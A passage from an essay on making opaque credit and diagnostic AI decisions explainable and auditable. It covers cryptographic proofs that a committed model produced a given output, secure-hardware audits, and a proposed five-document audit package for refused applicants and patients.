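A higher level gives more reason to believe that a finding is true of the system in use. The finding is still not an explanation, since every example conclusion Brundage and his co-authors give is about what the company or its model did or could do. They also suggest certificates should lapse or lose their rating automatically when the system changes materially. That would be useful for a credit model, which a bank may retrain several times a year.

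The fields in these formats that bear on explicability are:

| Condition | AI Verify report | Audit card | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers how or why | Ranking of inputs; reasons for choosing a less explainable model | None about the system | None |
| True of the system in use | Model file, test date, records of versions | Version, exclusions, access, what would make the results obsolete | Degree of confidence; comparison with the deployed model from the second level |
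| Reaches the person owed it | Check on whether users learn the factors behind decisions | Plain summary, definitions, who receives the results | None |
| Lets that person act | Check on feedback and redress | Contact for questions about the evaluation | None |
| Names who is responsible | Checks on roles and oversight, without names | Auditors only | Review of who is responsible for what |

A bank could combine the best fields from all three and still not explain why it refused the woman. It could also record the correct version number and then run a different model. Cryptography can solve the second problem.

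### Proving which model made the decision

An attestation is evidence that a particular model produced a particular result. The software company can provide one without showing its model to anyone:

1. It publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. The string does not reveal the weights, and the company cannot later match it to different ones.
2. When the bank submits an application, the company runs the model and also computes a proof that the committed weights gave this output.
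3. The applicant, her adviser or an auditor runs a program that checks the proof against the commitment, the application and the output.

The simple credit rule, 2 × income − 3 × debt, shows how a company can do this. The method uses a mathematical system in which anyone can add two public elements, *G* and *H*, as often as they like, but nobody can feasibly work out how many copies of *G* make up *H*. The company picks two secret numbers, say 17 and 5, although real ones would have dozens of digits. It then publishes its commitments to the two weights:

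- *A* = 2*G* + 17*H* for income
- *B* = −3*G* + 5*H* for debt

The woman has an income of 35 and a debt of 12, in thousands of euros. Anyone can use the published values to calculate 35*A* + 12*B*, which equals (70 − 36)*G* + (595 + 60)*H*, or 34*G* + 655*H*. The company gives her the score, 34, and the number 655. She calculates 34*G* + 655*H* and finds that it matches 35*A* + 12*B*. If the company had used other weights and told her 38, it would have needed a number *x* for which 38*G* + *xH* gave the same result, and nobody can feasibly find one.

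She has now confirmed that the committed weights gave her 34, without learning the weights. But if the company also proved that a debt of 10 would have given her 40, she could work out both weights from the two scores. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it reveals only that a statement is true. The company would prove only that her application scored below 40 and that the altered one scored at least 40. These proofs would verify her counterfactual, and she would not have to rely on an auditor having sampled her letter.

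*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a bank commits to its model, then gives each applicant a decision, a list of influential factors from LIME and a proof that it ran LIME correctly on that model. LIME works from random variations of the application, so a bank that chose them could steer the result. To prevent this, the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the variations. The applicant can check the proof in 0.12 seconds. The proof does not guarantee a good explanation, because LIME can describe a model poorly even when run correctly.

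#### Costs and model sizes

For a long time, proofs were too slow for language models, and on ordinary processors they still are. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, took almost nine minutes for a text of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). Graphics processors and better methods have made proofs much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for an earlier system, zkLLM, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives them for Solberg's own system and for Anthropic's FlashProve.

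| Source | Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Small neural networks and random forests | One LIME explanation | Up to 1.5 minutes | Yes |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, on zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Solberg, on Sable | 32 billion parameters | A text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
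| Solberg, on FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters, 16.15 billion of them used per token | By default, the one token that follows a text of 1,024 | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | Yes |

Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents at public prices for computing time, which is little compared with the cost of assessing a loan, but producing it takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Because the proof is not zero-knowledge, a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open models better.

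Both systems replace the original model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. Their proofs cover only this version, which can behave differently from the original. In one test, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. A bank would therefore have to make its decisions with the whole-number version for the proof to apply to them. FlashProve also does not detect whether someone has cut a reply short, so a refusal letter could lose its last sentence and still pass.

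Checks can take less computation if the developer gives up some secrecy or certainty. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds, but it checks only the neurons along a path through the network and has to reveal model weights. By contrast, *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs for commercial language-model services that need about 32 extra bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters. Hospitals may find this easier, since diagnostic models are often much smaller. *ZKTorch* (2025) proved every model in a standard benchmark, from small image-recognition networks to large language models, on a single server.

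#### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the developer and the auditor load the model, the audit program and the test data into such an area. The program runs there, the parties publish the signed result in a public register, and users can then check that the model they are using is the one that passed. A prototype ran typical audit tests on Llama-3.1.

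This arrangement lets an auditor keep her test questions secret from the developer, while the developer keeps its weights secret from her. It depends on the hardware being secure, whereas a cryptographic proof depends only on mathematical assumptions. Brundage and his co-authors mention a trial of a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

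#### Why an attestation explains nothing

Either method would largely solve the problem of substituted answers. Goyal and colleagues found that greater access to the model was decisive in detecting them. With an attestation, however, even an auditor with black-box access can be practically certain that the answers are genuine.

A loan applicant who verified her score of 34 would know only that the committed model had produced it. The same proof would work for a model that subtracted 10 points from every applicant with a foreign surname. The proof also would not show that the bank had entered her debt correctly, or that a loan officer had paid attention to the score. An attestation is valuable when it accompanies an output that explains something, such as a counterfactual.

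### A minimal audit package

Suppose the software company still refuses to show anyone its credit model, but lets an auditor query it, and the bank opens its records to her. Five documents would come close to meeting all the conditions:

1. **A letter to each refused applicant.** It states the data the model used, what part its score played in the decision, and at least one change that would have led to approval. If changing her sex or another protected characteristic would have reversed the refusal, the letter must include that too. It gives the name of the person who answers for the decision and the deadline for contesting it.
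2. **Proof that the letter is true.** The company publishes a commitment to each version of the model, and proves that the version in use refused the real application and would have approved the altered one. If it cannot produce such proofs, it deposits a sealed copy of each version with an independent custodian, so that the auditor can rerun decisions on it.
3. **A test of the letters.** The auditor takes a random sample, makes the changes they mention and reports how many were false. She also changes protected characteristics to find out whether the bank left any out. The regulator receives the full results, and the bank publishes a summary.
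4. **A sheet for loan officers.** It gives error rates for the main groups of applicants, the uses the auditor tested, and the cases in which officers should disregard the score.
5. **A record of responsibility.** It names the people who chose the model, set the cut-off score and decided to keep using it, with their reasons. The regulator receives the whole record, including the software company's answers about how it built the model.

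Each document would include the most useful entries from an audit card: the version, the auditor's access, who paid her, and the changes that would make her findings obsolete.

The letter gives the applicant an answer to her question and something to act on, and the proof and sample test establish that the answer is true. She needs the name in the letter because she is unlikely to see the record. The package omits a certificate because it would add nothing for her. It also omits a stand-in model, which would help a regulator look for faults but isn't needed to explain one refusal.

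In the running example, the woman's letter would show that the model used a debt of 12,000 euros. If 4,000 of that belonged to someone with a similar name, she could see the mistake at once. She could also see that correcting it would have brought her debt below the 10,000-euro limit for approval, which is a strong reason for the bank to reconsider.

The package has two serious gaps. It shows which inputs the decision depended on but not how the model used them, so it cannot rule out that the model uses a permitted input as a proxy for ethnicity. It also works best for forms with a limited number of fields, because an auditor cannot test every possible wording of a covering letter.

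### Changes for a diagnostic system

A hospital would need to adapt the package, because the doctor usually receives the system's output and then explains the diagnosis to the patient. The sheet for professionals therefore becomes the most important document. It should be based on a trial at that hospital and state how often the system misses the disease, how often it raises a false alarm, and how these rates differ between groups of patients.

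A counterfactual helps the doctor more than the patient. Suppose a sepsis model gave a low score, and the auditor finds that a slightly higher heart rate would have triggered an alert. The patient could not have chosen a higher heart rate, but her doctor could compare the finding with her symptoms and recognise that the model had given too much weight to one normal reading. If the model missed her infection, the hospital should give her this finding and explain why the staff did or did not notice the infection themselves.

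The record of responsibility must cover the alert threshold as well as the purchase. A hospital that raises the threshold to reduce false alarms accepts more missed cases, and an injured patient should be able to find out who made that decision and why.

### What the deployer must still add

An auditor can prepare or check all five documents but cannot justify the bank's decision to use the model. The bank has to explain why it needs an opaque model, why its cut-off score is reasonable, and why debt and income are fair grounds for refusing this kind of loan. It must also decide whether any gain in accuracy is worth the loss of clarity.

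The person named in the letter also needs the authority to reverse a refusal and enough time to read the applicant's reply. A named employee who can only repeat the score would satisfy little more than the wording of the fifth condition. The bank must therefore train its staff, correct wrong data when applicants report it, and send the letters early enough for applicants to respond.

Finally, the bank must act on what the auditor finds. If 30 letters in a sample of 200 are false, correcting only those 30 doesn't help applicants outside the sample who also received false letters. The bank would have to check every letter from that version of the model, replace the false ones, and reopen the deadline for anyone it had misled.
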